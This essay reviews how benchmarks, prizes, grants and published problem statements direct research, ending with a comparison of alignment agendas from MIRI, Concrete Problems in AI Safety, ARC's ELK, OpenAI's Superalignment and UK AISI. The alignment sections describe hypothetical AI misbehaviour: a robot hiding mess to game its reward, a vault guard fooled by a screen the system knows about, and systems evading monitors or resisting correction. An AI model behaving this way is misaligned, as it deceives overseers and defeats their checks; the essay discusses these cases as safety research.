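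Neither test is saturated yet, but at this rate researchers have very little time to learn what a score means before the test stops being useful. ImageNet, by contrast, was a decade old when Recht and colleagues published their retest. A test made of real paid projects needs less of this checking than an exam does, because each project is a small part of the goal itself.

### What a dominant score may cost

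The statistician David Donoho argued in 2024 that shared data, shared code and open challenges speed up research by letting people build on each other's results with almost no friction. Recht replied that machine learning then works like a huge search, in which researchers concentrate on goals where they can make step-by-step progress and ignore the rest.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, try to describe what the field loses this way. They borrow the biological term *exaptation*, for when a trait that evolved for one function later serves another. For example, some jaw bones of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Research ideas can also turn out to have a second use, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. Lotfi and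 colleagues call the loss of abandoned ideas an "exaptation tax".

Their best example is neural networks, which did worse than rival methods on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, though a few researchers kept working on them. Part of the mathematics for training them first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors, which did not mention neural networks. Translation researchers later developed attention, a technique that became central to language models and to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. In 1995, nobody who wanted to predict protein shapes would have thought of funding translation research.

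Lotfi and colleagues accept the obvious objection that benchmarks have been enormously successful, but they think this success mostly drew on ideas that people had developed under other conditions. Another objection is that their examples all survived, and so cannot show that anything was lost. They concede that nobody can observe the lost ideas, and compare the situation to protecting species whose value is still unknown. The comparison is only partly convincing, because biologists can count the species that have disappeared.

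Benchmarks have also revived interest in neglected ideas. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but skeptics took them seriously only after DARPA's contests. Neural networks won similar acceptance with AlexNet in 2012. In both cases, good scores persuaded skeptics after years of argument had failed. But researchers had to keep working on each method until it was good enough to win. This fits the simulations in which a community did better when some members paid little attention to the current leader.

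To protect such people, Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for performance and accept the best from each list. They consider this most urgent for research on safety and interpretability, where people do not yet agree on what counts as success.

In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes changing what counts as evidence. Researchers would state an idea about how a system works, derive an observable pattern from it and design an experiment to look for that pattern. For example, theorists have proved that an infinitely wide neural network behaves during training like a much simpler model. If the idea carries over to real networks, they should follow the simple model early in training, and wider ones should follow it more closely. A small group can test this without beating any record.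 But reviewers would again have to judge which ideas deserve attention, and AI researchers before 1987 could not agree on that.

### The field that would have existed without benchmarks

AI researchers before 1987 had no shared tests and made slow progress, but they also had weak computers and little digital data, so comparing that period with later machine learning does not isolate the effect of shared tests. The statistical approach to speech did not depend on DARPA. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had been developing it since the 1970s, so it would probably have spread eventually, and the contests may have sped this up by anywhere from one year to ten.

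Publication data cannot settle how benchmarks have steered machine learning research. They may contain no trace of a student who gave up an unfashionable method in 2014, or of a paper that reviewers rejected because it did not set a record. Interviews can recover some of these stories, but researchers who stayed in the field are much easier to find than those who left.

A better approach might be to compare research communities that adopted benchmarks at different times. Speech researchers, for example, had them well before many other groups. But researchers tend to agree on a benchmark once their methods work well enough to be worth comparing, so progress might have sped up then even without one.

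Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse than basic science does. They may be right about a whole field's history, but researchers can test narrower questions with experiments. For example, a large conference could tell the reviewers of a random half of its submissions to ignore whether a paper sets a record, then check five years later which accepted papers other researchers were still using.

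## Natural experiments and trials: what moves researchers to other problems

Few funders would award prizes or grants at random, the way a conference could split its submissions, so economists mostly have to look for cases in which a rule or an accident rewarded some people but not others like them. They have found such cases in Victorian farm shows, biomedical laboratories and programming contests. They have also run surveys and laboratory games in which they set the rewards themselves.

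### Medals and money for farm machines

From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year, moving from town to town. A year ahead, it announced which kinds of machine it would reward and what the winners would get. Awards like these, promised in advance for a stated result, are called *inducement prizes*. Engineers tested the reapers on working farms and measured how hard horses had to pull each plough. The judges could also withhold a prize, as DARPA did in 2004. In 1877 they decided that no sheaf-binding machine worked well enough to earn the gold medal, and an improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it the next year.

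Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and sorted the machines into twelve categories. They checked whether a category attracted more entrants and patents in years when the Society offered more for it, after allowing for general trends.

| Change in the rewards for a category | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|
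| Twice the prize money | 7% more | under 1% more |
| One extra medal of any kind | 12% more | 8% more |
| One extra gold medal | 53% more | 12–16% more |

The cash prizes covered on average about a third of the price of a single winning machine, and manufacturers complained that even the winners lost money. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same brought 23% more entrants, but raising the average value didn't bring any more. Inventors seem to have mainly wanted the Society's approval, which they could use in advertisements.

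The years 1856 to 1872 provide the best test of whether prizes led to more patents or the Society simply offered prizes for machines that inventors were already improving. During those years, the prizes followed a three-year cycle that the Society had fixed in 1855: tilling and draining one year, growing and harvesting crops the next, and preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance. Brunt and colleagues also counted separately the patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that the invention was valuable. An extra medal brought 18% more of these patents.

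The evidence on patents is still thin. Brunt and colleagues found no reliable effect over the whole century, so their case depends on 17 years. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in all the schedules they found, so a few awards determined the gold-medal figures. Some of the medal effects also became unreliable once the calculation included cash prizes. Inventors may have patented machines that they would otherwise have kept secret, or delayed an invention until its category was up for a prize.

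It is also unclear how much the prizes drew inventors away from other work. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation years, 95 switched categories, but prizes did not detectably raise the odds of a switch. Patents also increased among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the announcements what farmers needed. The 2011 paper concluded that redirection could not explain the increase in patents, but in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concede that it explains part of the increase. The prizes therefore probably redirected some inventors and also encouraged some extra work, in unknown proportions.

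### Publicity, and the inventors who stayed away

At the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, juries gave prizes to exhibits that already existed. Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, compared later US patents in the winning technologies with patents in the technologies of other exhibits. Patenting rose by 40% more for the winners, after allowing for earlier trends in each technology. A comparison with technologies that *Scientific American* had described on its front page suggested that much of the benefit came from publicity. But the juries may have picked technologies in which patenting was about to grow faster anyway, and adjusting for earlier trends would not rule that out.

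Prizes can also fail to attract the people with the best ideas. The Royal Society of Arts, which began offering prizes in the eighteenth century, at first refused to reward patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, which matches several thousand of the society's prizes to patent records, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually chose a patent over a prize. The agricultural society avoided this conflict by letting inventors have both.

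A history that covers only prize winners leaves out everyone who did not compete. Khan, in *Inventing Prizes*, warns that debates about prizes rely on a few famous stories that may mislead, including that of the British prize for finding longitude at sea. John Harrison solved that problem with a clock in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the award's conditions lasted until 1773.

### The price of changing a scientist's topic

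The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets biomedical researchers propose almost any project, but it also issues calls for work on topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Myers measured how far a call was from a scientist's usual work by comparing its wording with the scientist's earlier abstracts.

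People who answered the generous calls were more likely to win grants than other NIH applicants, and their grants were larger. If scientists could change topics without difficulty, more of them would have applied to these calls until competition removed the advantage. The advantage that remained therefore measures how hard it is for scientists to change topics.

A generous call also attracts rivals, which discourages some people from applying and makes scientists look less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore first predicted how many scientists would apply to each call, given its topic and budget, and then estimated how each scientist responded to the money when expecting that many rivals.

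Scientists responded much more to the topic than to the money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money buys a change of topic of about 1%.

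An early draft of the study estimated that shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to a quotation in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small shift, and *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) compares working on a slightly different topic to testing a vaccine against a new virus with the same animals and approach.

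New equipment and skills probably account for part of the cost, but scientists also care about choosing their own work. In 2004 Scott Stern compared job offers that several companies had made to the same young biologists, and found that jobs with more freedom to do and publish science tended to pay less.

Whether a funder has to keep paying depends on whether researchers stay with the new problems after the grant ends. Dinerstein, summarizing the 2018 draft, writes that many researchers went back to their earlier interests. In the 2024 slides, Myers concludes that the changes last. The slides are the better guide because they are more recent and Myers did the analysis. The published article also finds that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

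Funding for one topic can also produce results in others. Myers's slides describe a 2019 study in which Pierre Azoulay and colleagues linked NIH grants to company patents. NIH reviewers score applications, but the NIH awards grants by rank, so some research areas get more grants than their scores alone would predict. Azoulay and colleagues used this extra funding to estimate that another $10 million leads to 2.3 more patents by private companies. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Directed funding is therefore worth more than its intended results alone, but funders have limited control over where the benefits go.

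### Rivals and haste

Scientists who work on a well-known problem have to worry that someone else will solve it first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race to publish a protein's structure got 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. The losing teams therefore keep much of the credit, but the loss is large enough to make people hurry.

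Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this hurry affects the work. They used the Protein Data Bank, the archive of measured protein structures on which DeepMind trained AlphaFold. The archive is unusually suitable because it records how sharp each structure is and how well it fits the measurements, regardless of how important anyone thinks it is. Hill and Stein used facts that biologists would have known before starting a project, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often others would cite the structure, and they called this prediction the project's potential.

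They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins had about a 10% chance of being the subject of a race, compared with 6% for the low-potential ones. Scientists finished their work on the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The gap in quality might exist only because promising proteins are harder to measure well. Larger proteins usually are harder, but allowing for size reduced the gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also had a comparison group, the publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose job was to measure a wide variety of proteins and release the results. These groups had less reason to race because they published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories.

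The quality of the public groups' work also fell as potential rose, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Hill and Stein use the difference of 0.4 between the two kinds of laboratory as their estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative because the public groups may have cared a little about coming first. On the least promising proteins, the two kinds of laboratory did equally good work. The comparison is imperfect because the public groups chose their own proteins and may have picked the easier of the promising ones.

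The public groups also released their structures more than a year sooner on average, mostly because they did not wait to write a paper. Their example suggests that scientists can release results quickly without racing each other, if someone pays them to produce a shared resource.

To test the explanation directly, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on it expected to spend 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, a drop of 3.4% on an index of six. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned work in every field and lowered its planned quality in nearly all. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted responded, and plans for an imaginary project are weaker evidence than structures in an archive. But Leonid Tiokhin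 and Maxime Derex had found a similar pattern in a 2019 laboratory game, where players who competed to be first guessed from less information and were wrong more often.

Haste does little harm when others can add to the first result. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had rushed and covered only half as many, someone could have added the rest later without repeating anything. Haste does more harm with protein structures. Suppose a team could get a sharp structure in a year but rushes out a blurred one in six months. A second team that needs the sharp one usually has to grow new crystals and spend a full year, so the field spends eighteen months on a result that could have taken twelve.

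Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion after 1971, based on $120,000 to repeat a typical structure. Until it is redone, a blurred structure may be good enough to suggest what a protein does but too poor for designing a drug. About 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories were less sharp than drug designers usually need.

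This finding matters for organizing problems because, as Hill and Stein point out, promising projects attract rivals only if researchers agree on which ones are promising. Structural biologists knew unusually clearly which problems were unsolved, and in the survey they expected a project's high potential to attract more additional rivals than other scientists did. A famous list of problems creates the same kind of agreement. It probably makes the harm from rushed work worse, especially where a quick answer is hard to correct later.

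### When more entrants help

People may also try less hard when they have more rivals, because each person is less likely to win. In 2011 Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani studied this in thousands of contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. They found that adding entrants lowered effort on average. But on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where nobody could tell which approach would work, larger contests produced better top solutions.

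An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose ten entrants each have a 5% chance of an exceptional solution. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. With twenty entrants, each makes less effort and has only a 4% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 56%. A routine problem that everyone can solve doesn't require a lucky idea, so additional entrants only reduce the effort each one puts into a good answer.

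This is a reason to open a hard, uncertain problem to many people and to limit the number who compete on a routine one. However, TopCoder's programmers lost very little if they failed. A scientist who spends five years on a losing approach may have to leave the field. That risk would discourage many of the people with unusual ideas whom a large contest is supposed to attract.

### Room to fail

In 2013, Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested whether pay can make people more willing to try something new. They had people run a lemonade stand on a computer. Players started with a location and recipe that made a reasonable profit, but they could find a better combination by searching. One group got a fixed wage, another got a share of the profits throughout, and a third got a share only of the profits from the second half of the game. The third group explored the most and was most likely to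 find the best strategy.

Suppose the familiar recipe earns $10 in each of 20 rounds. A player can instead spend five rounds earning $4 while looking for a better recipe, with a one-in-two chance of finding one that earns $15. Over all 20 rounds, searching earns $207.50 on average, compared with $200 for staying put, so a cautious player whose pay depends on profits from every round will stay put. If pay depends only on the last ten rounds, searching earns $125 on average, compared with $100 for staying put. The player is then still rewarded for finding a better recipe but doesn't bear the early losses. A player on a fixed wage earns the same either way.

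Ederer and Manso also found that players explored less when poor early results could end their game. Many researchers face the same threat when a grant comes up for renewal.

The best-known evidence on scientists is a 2011 study by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso. They looked at biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funded for renewable five-year terms. The institute chose people instead of projects, let them change direction and was forgiving at the first review. NIH grants were usually shorter and tied to a particular project. Azoulay and colleagues compared these biologists with similar scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers but relied mainly on NIH grants.

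The Hughes biologists produced more of the most highly cited papers and moved into topics that were new to them. They also published more papers that did badly by their own earlier standards, as expected if they were taking more risks. But the institute may have seen promise in them that their records did not show, and it also gave them money, prestige and detailed advice, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the institute's tolerance of failure.

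In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated some of these features by offering a representative sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly chosen amounts and durations. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Someone who may lose their job in three years probably gets little freedom from a ten-year grant. Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists race partly to win the next grant. But the effects were small, and the researchers knew that no money was on offer.

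### From short studies to distant targets

These studies measured short-term results. Brunt and colleagues counted patents in the year of the show, and the typical project in Hill and Stein's study took less than two years. None of the studies followed a field long enough to see whether it reached a target decades away. Patents, citations and game profits are also proxies, and they can rise while a field moves away from its target. Computer chess tournaments in the 1980s, for example, would have looked successful by the number of entrants and improvements.

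The farm prizes were safer in this respect because a machine that can reap a field in front of judges can probably reap a farmer's field too. Medals for a test less like the real task might attract as many entrants but do less good.

These studies also provide little evidence about how the framing of a problem affects researchers. They compare people who faced different rewards, topics, deadlines or numbers of rivals, but none offered the same reward for the same goal stated in two ways. Evidence on whether a precise problem or a broad one serves a field better still comes mainly from case histories.

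The estimated costs of redirecting researchers apply to people who already have a specialty. A student choosing a first topic has no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation to leave behind. A well-known problem may therefore attract students at little cost, even if redirecting an established laboratory to it would cost millions of dollars. If so, funding senior researchers is the fastest way to change a field, but a good problem may change it more over twenty years by attracting students.

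Recognition looks like a cheaper reward than cash. Mathematicians wanted to join the "honors class" by solving Hilbert's problems, even without prize money. But Hilbert was already famous, and farmers trusted the Royal Agricultural Society's engineers. In a young field where people disagree about what counts as progress, a medal may mean little to anyone outside the group that awards it.

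## Alignment: problem statements written to direct the field

None of those studies gave researchers the same goal stated in two ways. Alignment research comes close by accident, because five groups each published a different statement of what alignment researchers should work on between 2014 and 2025. The problems they chose ranged from the mathematics of an ideal reasoner to keeping a robot from breaking vases. The comparison is rough because the groups also wrote in different years and had very different amounts of money.

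The field is small enough that a problem statement that attracted even thirty people made a visible difference. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025.

### MIRI's ideal reasoner

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a technical agenda in 2014 and a revised version in 2017 under the name *agent foundations*. In it, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein looked for problems that would remain even if computing power were unlimited. They used chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. By 1950 Claude Shannon could describe a program that would play perfectly if it had unlimited time, so engineers knew what they were trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that, even with unlimited computing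 power, nobody could yet write a program that reliably pursues a goal people have given it.

They asked how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself, how it could trust a successor smarter than it is, and how designers could build one that doesn't resist correction. They also asked how a machine should judge mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this last question, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, however long the proof would take to find.

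In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues answered the question about unproved claims by treating beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

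Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7. A trader who sells one share in each claim collects 20 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten. The trader averages a profit of 10 cents per sale, with no limit on the total. Prices have to settle near 10 cents to prevent this, unless someone can compute the digits quickly.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this condition. It goes through all possible trading strategies, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one firm. Each day it sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The prices become consistent with logic and reflect patterns in mathematics before anyone proves them. A logical inductor can even come to assign a high probability to the consistency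 of its own axioms, which Gödel showed those axioms cannot prove.

The program is far too slow to use, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the prices take to become good. Mathematicians could check the proof, but there was no test of whether it had brought safe AI any closer. The agenda attracted a small group of people, most of them strong in mathematics. MIRI moved much of its effort to unpublished research in 2018, reported in 2020 that this had largely failed, and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 as it turned to policy.

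The work has since moved to Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers founded in 2026. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists Garrabrant among the team's five members. Gillen thinks their research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

Some of the agenda's by-products spread much more widely than its theorems. Gillen lists *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how training might produce a system with a goal of its own, among the results of this tradition. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, now runs a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods on real models.

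### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. They wrote for machine-learning researchers, many of whom thought that worries about superintelligence were too speculative to work on. They therefore described accidents that an ordinary cleaning robot might cause:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
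- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from limited feedback which things on the floor are rubbish.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways to mop, but it must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

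"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested experiments for each problem. A student with one computer could start on them and usually tell whether a method had worked. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned several of the problems into tiny grid worlds, in which a simulated robot can score well while doing something its designers would dislike.

Side effects are harder to define than they look. If designers penalize a robot for every change to a room, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. Designers could instead penalize only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing. But suppose the robot's job is to lift a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so after earning its reward the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers found fixes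 for this and tested them in grid worlds. It is less clear how much this work helped with language models, where designers have no simple list of objects whose changes they could count.

Work on oversight had much larger effects. In 2017 Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, worked with Leike, Amodei and others to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 answers were enough. OpenAI later used this kind of training to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Christiano had been writing about learning from human approval before 2016, so the problem list doesn't fully account for this work.

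*Concrete Problems* gave newcomers better places to start than MIRI's agenda did, but it also changed the problem. It treats oversight mostly as a problem of feedback that takes too much time or money to provide. When systems are more capable than people, the feedback may also be wrong, because people can't tell good work from bad.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In December 2021 ARC published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), which is about feedback that may be wrong.

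The example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, then picks the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that there is a screen and that the diamond is gone. ARC asked how to train a "reporter", an added part of the system that answers questions honestly using what the system has worked out.

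The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about thousands of videos in which people can see what happened, and to reward correct answers. This method can't distinguish a reporter that translates the system's knowledge from one that predicts what a person watching the video would say, because both would answer every question correctly. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and nobody has correct answers to train on in those cases.

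ARC worked on this as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker then describes a way the system might turn out in which the method produces the wrong reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this outcome is likely. For example, a builder might favor simple reporters, because imitating a person's judgment sounds complicated. The breaker replies that the system may represent the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge is even more complicated. The builder then has to change the method or start again.

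The game let a newcomer with no computer or reputation learn within an afternoon why an idea fails. In early 2022 ARC also offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. The Loebner Prize also paid people who had not reached its goal, but the ELK judges read how each proposal worked and paid for ideas that needed a new counterexample to refute them.

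ARC required solutions to work in the worst case, which excluded the easy tricks that ruined the conversation contest. But this requirement also means the problem may have no solution, and Kuhn counted a problem as a puzzle only if it was sure to have one. A method that worked for every system anyone builds would still fail if a breaker could imagine a stranger system that defeats it.

Other researchers also tried to find out what a model knows, but without ARC's rule that a method fails if a breaker can describe a plausible case where it wouldn't work. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched inside language models for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as beliefs about truth should. A year later a team at DeepMind showed that signals unrelated to truth can pass the same test, much as a breaker would have predicted. ARC moved on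 to a mathematical theory of how to explain what a neural network does.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

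The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and let it do most of the remaining work. To do this, the team would need to train the system on tasks that people can't judge, check the result, and test the whole process on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Burns had joined OpenAI, and in December 2023 he and his colleagues published a small-scale version of the training problem. In it, a weak model supervises a stronger one, and a score measures how much of its ability the stronger model keeps. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

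Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after just over ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20%. In late 2025 the company still had no named successor to the team, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

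The team ended before its July 2027 deadline, so its end is weak evidence about whether the problem was a good one. It mostly shows what can happen when a single company owns both the problem and the computers that people need to work on it. The framing is still in use. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads a team working on a similar problem, and several groups now use AI systems to do alignment research.

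### The UK's list for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project's two general questions were how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how to design systems that don't try.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these questions by academic discipline and tells readers to go straight to their own discipline. Learning theorists, for example, can work on why a model that did well in training may act unsafely in a different setting. Other parts are for researchers in fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science.

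This was a sensible way to attract outsiders if they cared more about a familiar topic than about money, as the biomedical scientists in Myers's study did.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and in February 2026 announced 60 grants. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and whether designers could shape a system's behavior by choosing what it remembers.

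Grant applications are weak evidence that researchers have changed direction, because people can describe work they already do in a funder's words. For example, the physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both of Stanford, will test a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop. The method follows a known probability distribution, so its results may be easier to predict. The project will also examine whether that predictability helps people steer a model toward safer behavior, which would give the method a second use. Otherwise, the grant will have paid for ordinary research on training.

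When it announced the grants, AISI promised a second round for the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later reported that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. Meanwhile, several of the institute's alignment researchers had left, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. In June, they joined with the research group Timaeus to start a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), which they soon renamed Resolution.

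Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base alone is about three times the £27 million that the Alignment Project gave out. Resolution's founders want the new organization to pursue several lines of theory and experiment together, so that partial success in one can fill a gap in another. They also expect AI to speed up the theory, and they cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a sign that it can.

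### The charge of drift

In July 2022 Nate Soares, by then head of MIRI, went through other researchers' plans and explained why most of them seemed to miss the hard part of alignment. He calls the hard part the *sharp left turn*, when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behavior does not. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* gives an example from evolution. The human sex drive led reliably to reproduction until people became capable enough to invent condoms. Someone who studied only earlier humans would have thought the drive well matched to the goal of reproduction.

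If Soares is right, people may learn little about the systems that matter from methods that work on today's models, and a field could make steady progress for years without getting closer to its target. He thought almost nobody was working on this problem.

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, tries to explain why researchers drift toward easier problems. It starts from the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The drift can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest, as with two hypothetical new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Bob picks an easier problem and soon has modest results. He feels that he is making progress, and funders can see it too, so he stays and they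 keep paying him.

This could change a field quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, one in five of those on hard problems and four in five of those on easy ones get results, and everyone else leaves. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter more.

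Wentworth acknowledges that the same process would happen if the easy problems were also the right ones, but he assumes they are not and doesn't try to persuade people who disagree. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc, who can keep going without regular signs of success. A commenter on the essay points out that if good work can go years without visible results, funders can't tell whom to support.

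Resolution's founders make a narrower version of the charge. Their launch announcement described most safety research at AI companies as having "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They stayed independent partly because they feared that urgent work on current systems would absorb them too. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a similar shift in the field, apparently with approval, from open-ended questions to concrete problems such as how to build auditable safety standards.

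### Defenses of tractable work

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thinks a young field should solve problems that several camps agree matter. Alignment researchers disagree about how AI will develop, so a result that depends on one theory is useless if that theory is wrong. Shared problems also let people from different camps judge each other's work. But a strict version of this rule would deny support to ideas that only one camp believes in, such as neural networks in the 1990s.

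In their 2022 essay series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for well-defined subproblems. Most machine-learning researchers can't begin with "align superintelligence", so they need a smaller problem that keeps some important feature of the large one and lets them measure whether a method helps. On this view, Alice failed partly because nobody had divided ELK into pieces she could finish. This approach depends on someone choosing pieces that are really part of the target problem, and the pronoun test shows that experts can choose wrongly even when they try hard.

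In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined the Superalignment team, made the same charge against the theorists. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he was skeptical of Christiano's mathematical work at ARC because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". On this view, theorists work on elegant problems they know how to think about, while the solution will come from trial and error on real models. Aschenbrenner may be right about how developers make models more capable, but they can see at once when a capability experiment has failed, whereas a failure of alignment may stay hidden until the system is in use.

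Many researchers don't expect a single solution and hope to lower the risk by combining partial measures, such as better training data, tests before release, monitors that read a model's reasoning, and limits on what it may do on its own. Suppose four measures each stop 70% of dangerous failures. If they fail independently, less than 1% of failures get past all four. But if all four miss the same 30%, because those failures come from one kind of system that can get past every measure, using all four stops no more failures than using one.

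Soares and the people who favor partial measures disagree mainly about which of two cases is more realistic. In a sharp left turn, abilities would jump suddenly and all the measures would fail together. If abilities instead grow gradually, researchers can see one measure weaken and repair it while the others hold. Evidence from current models bears on this disagreement only indirectly, because both sides expect partial measures to work fairly well for now.

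### Where people went

The review by Arb Research estimates how many full-time staff each research agenda had in 2025, which is the closest thing to a count of where effort has gone. The last column shows which of the five problem statements each agenda most resembles.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Closest problem statement |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behavior through training ("iterative alignment") | more than 500 | *Concrete Problems*, loosely |
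| Working out models' internal mechanisms | 100–200 | none |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 20–70 | *Concrete Problems* |
| Extracting what models know | 20–40 | ELK |
| Weak models supervising stronger ones | 2–20 | Superalignment |
| Proofs that a training process is safe in the limit | 5–10 | the Alignment Project |
| Formal explanations of networks (ARC's later work) | 1–10 | ELK |
| Agents that keep their goals when they modify themselves | 1–10 | MIRI's agenda |

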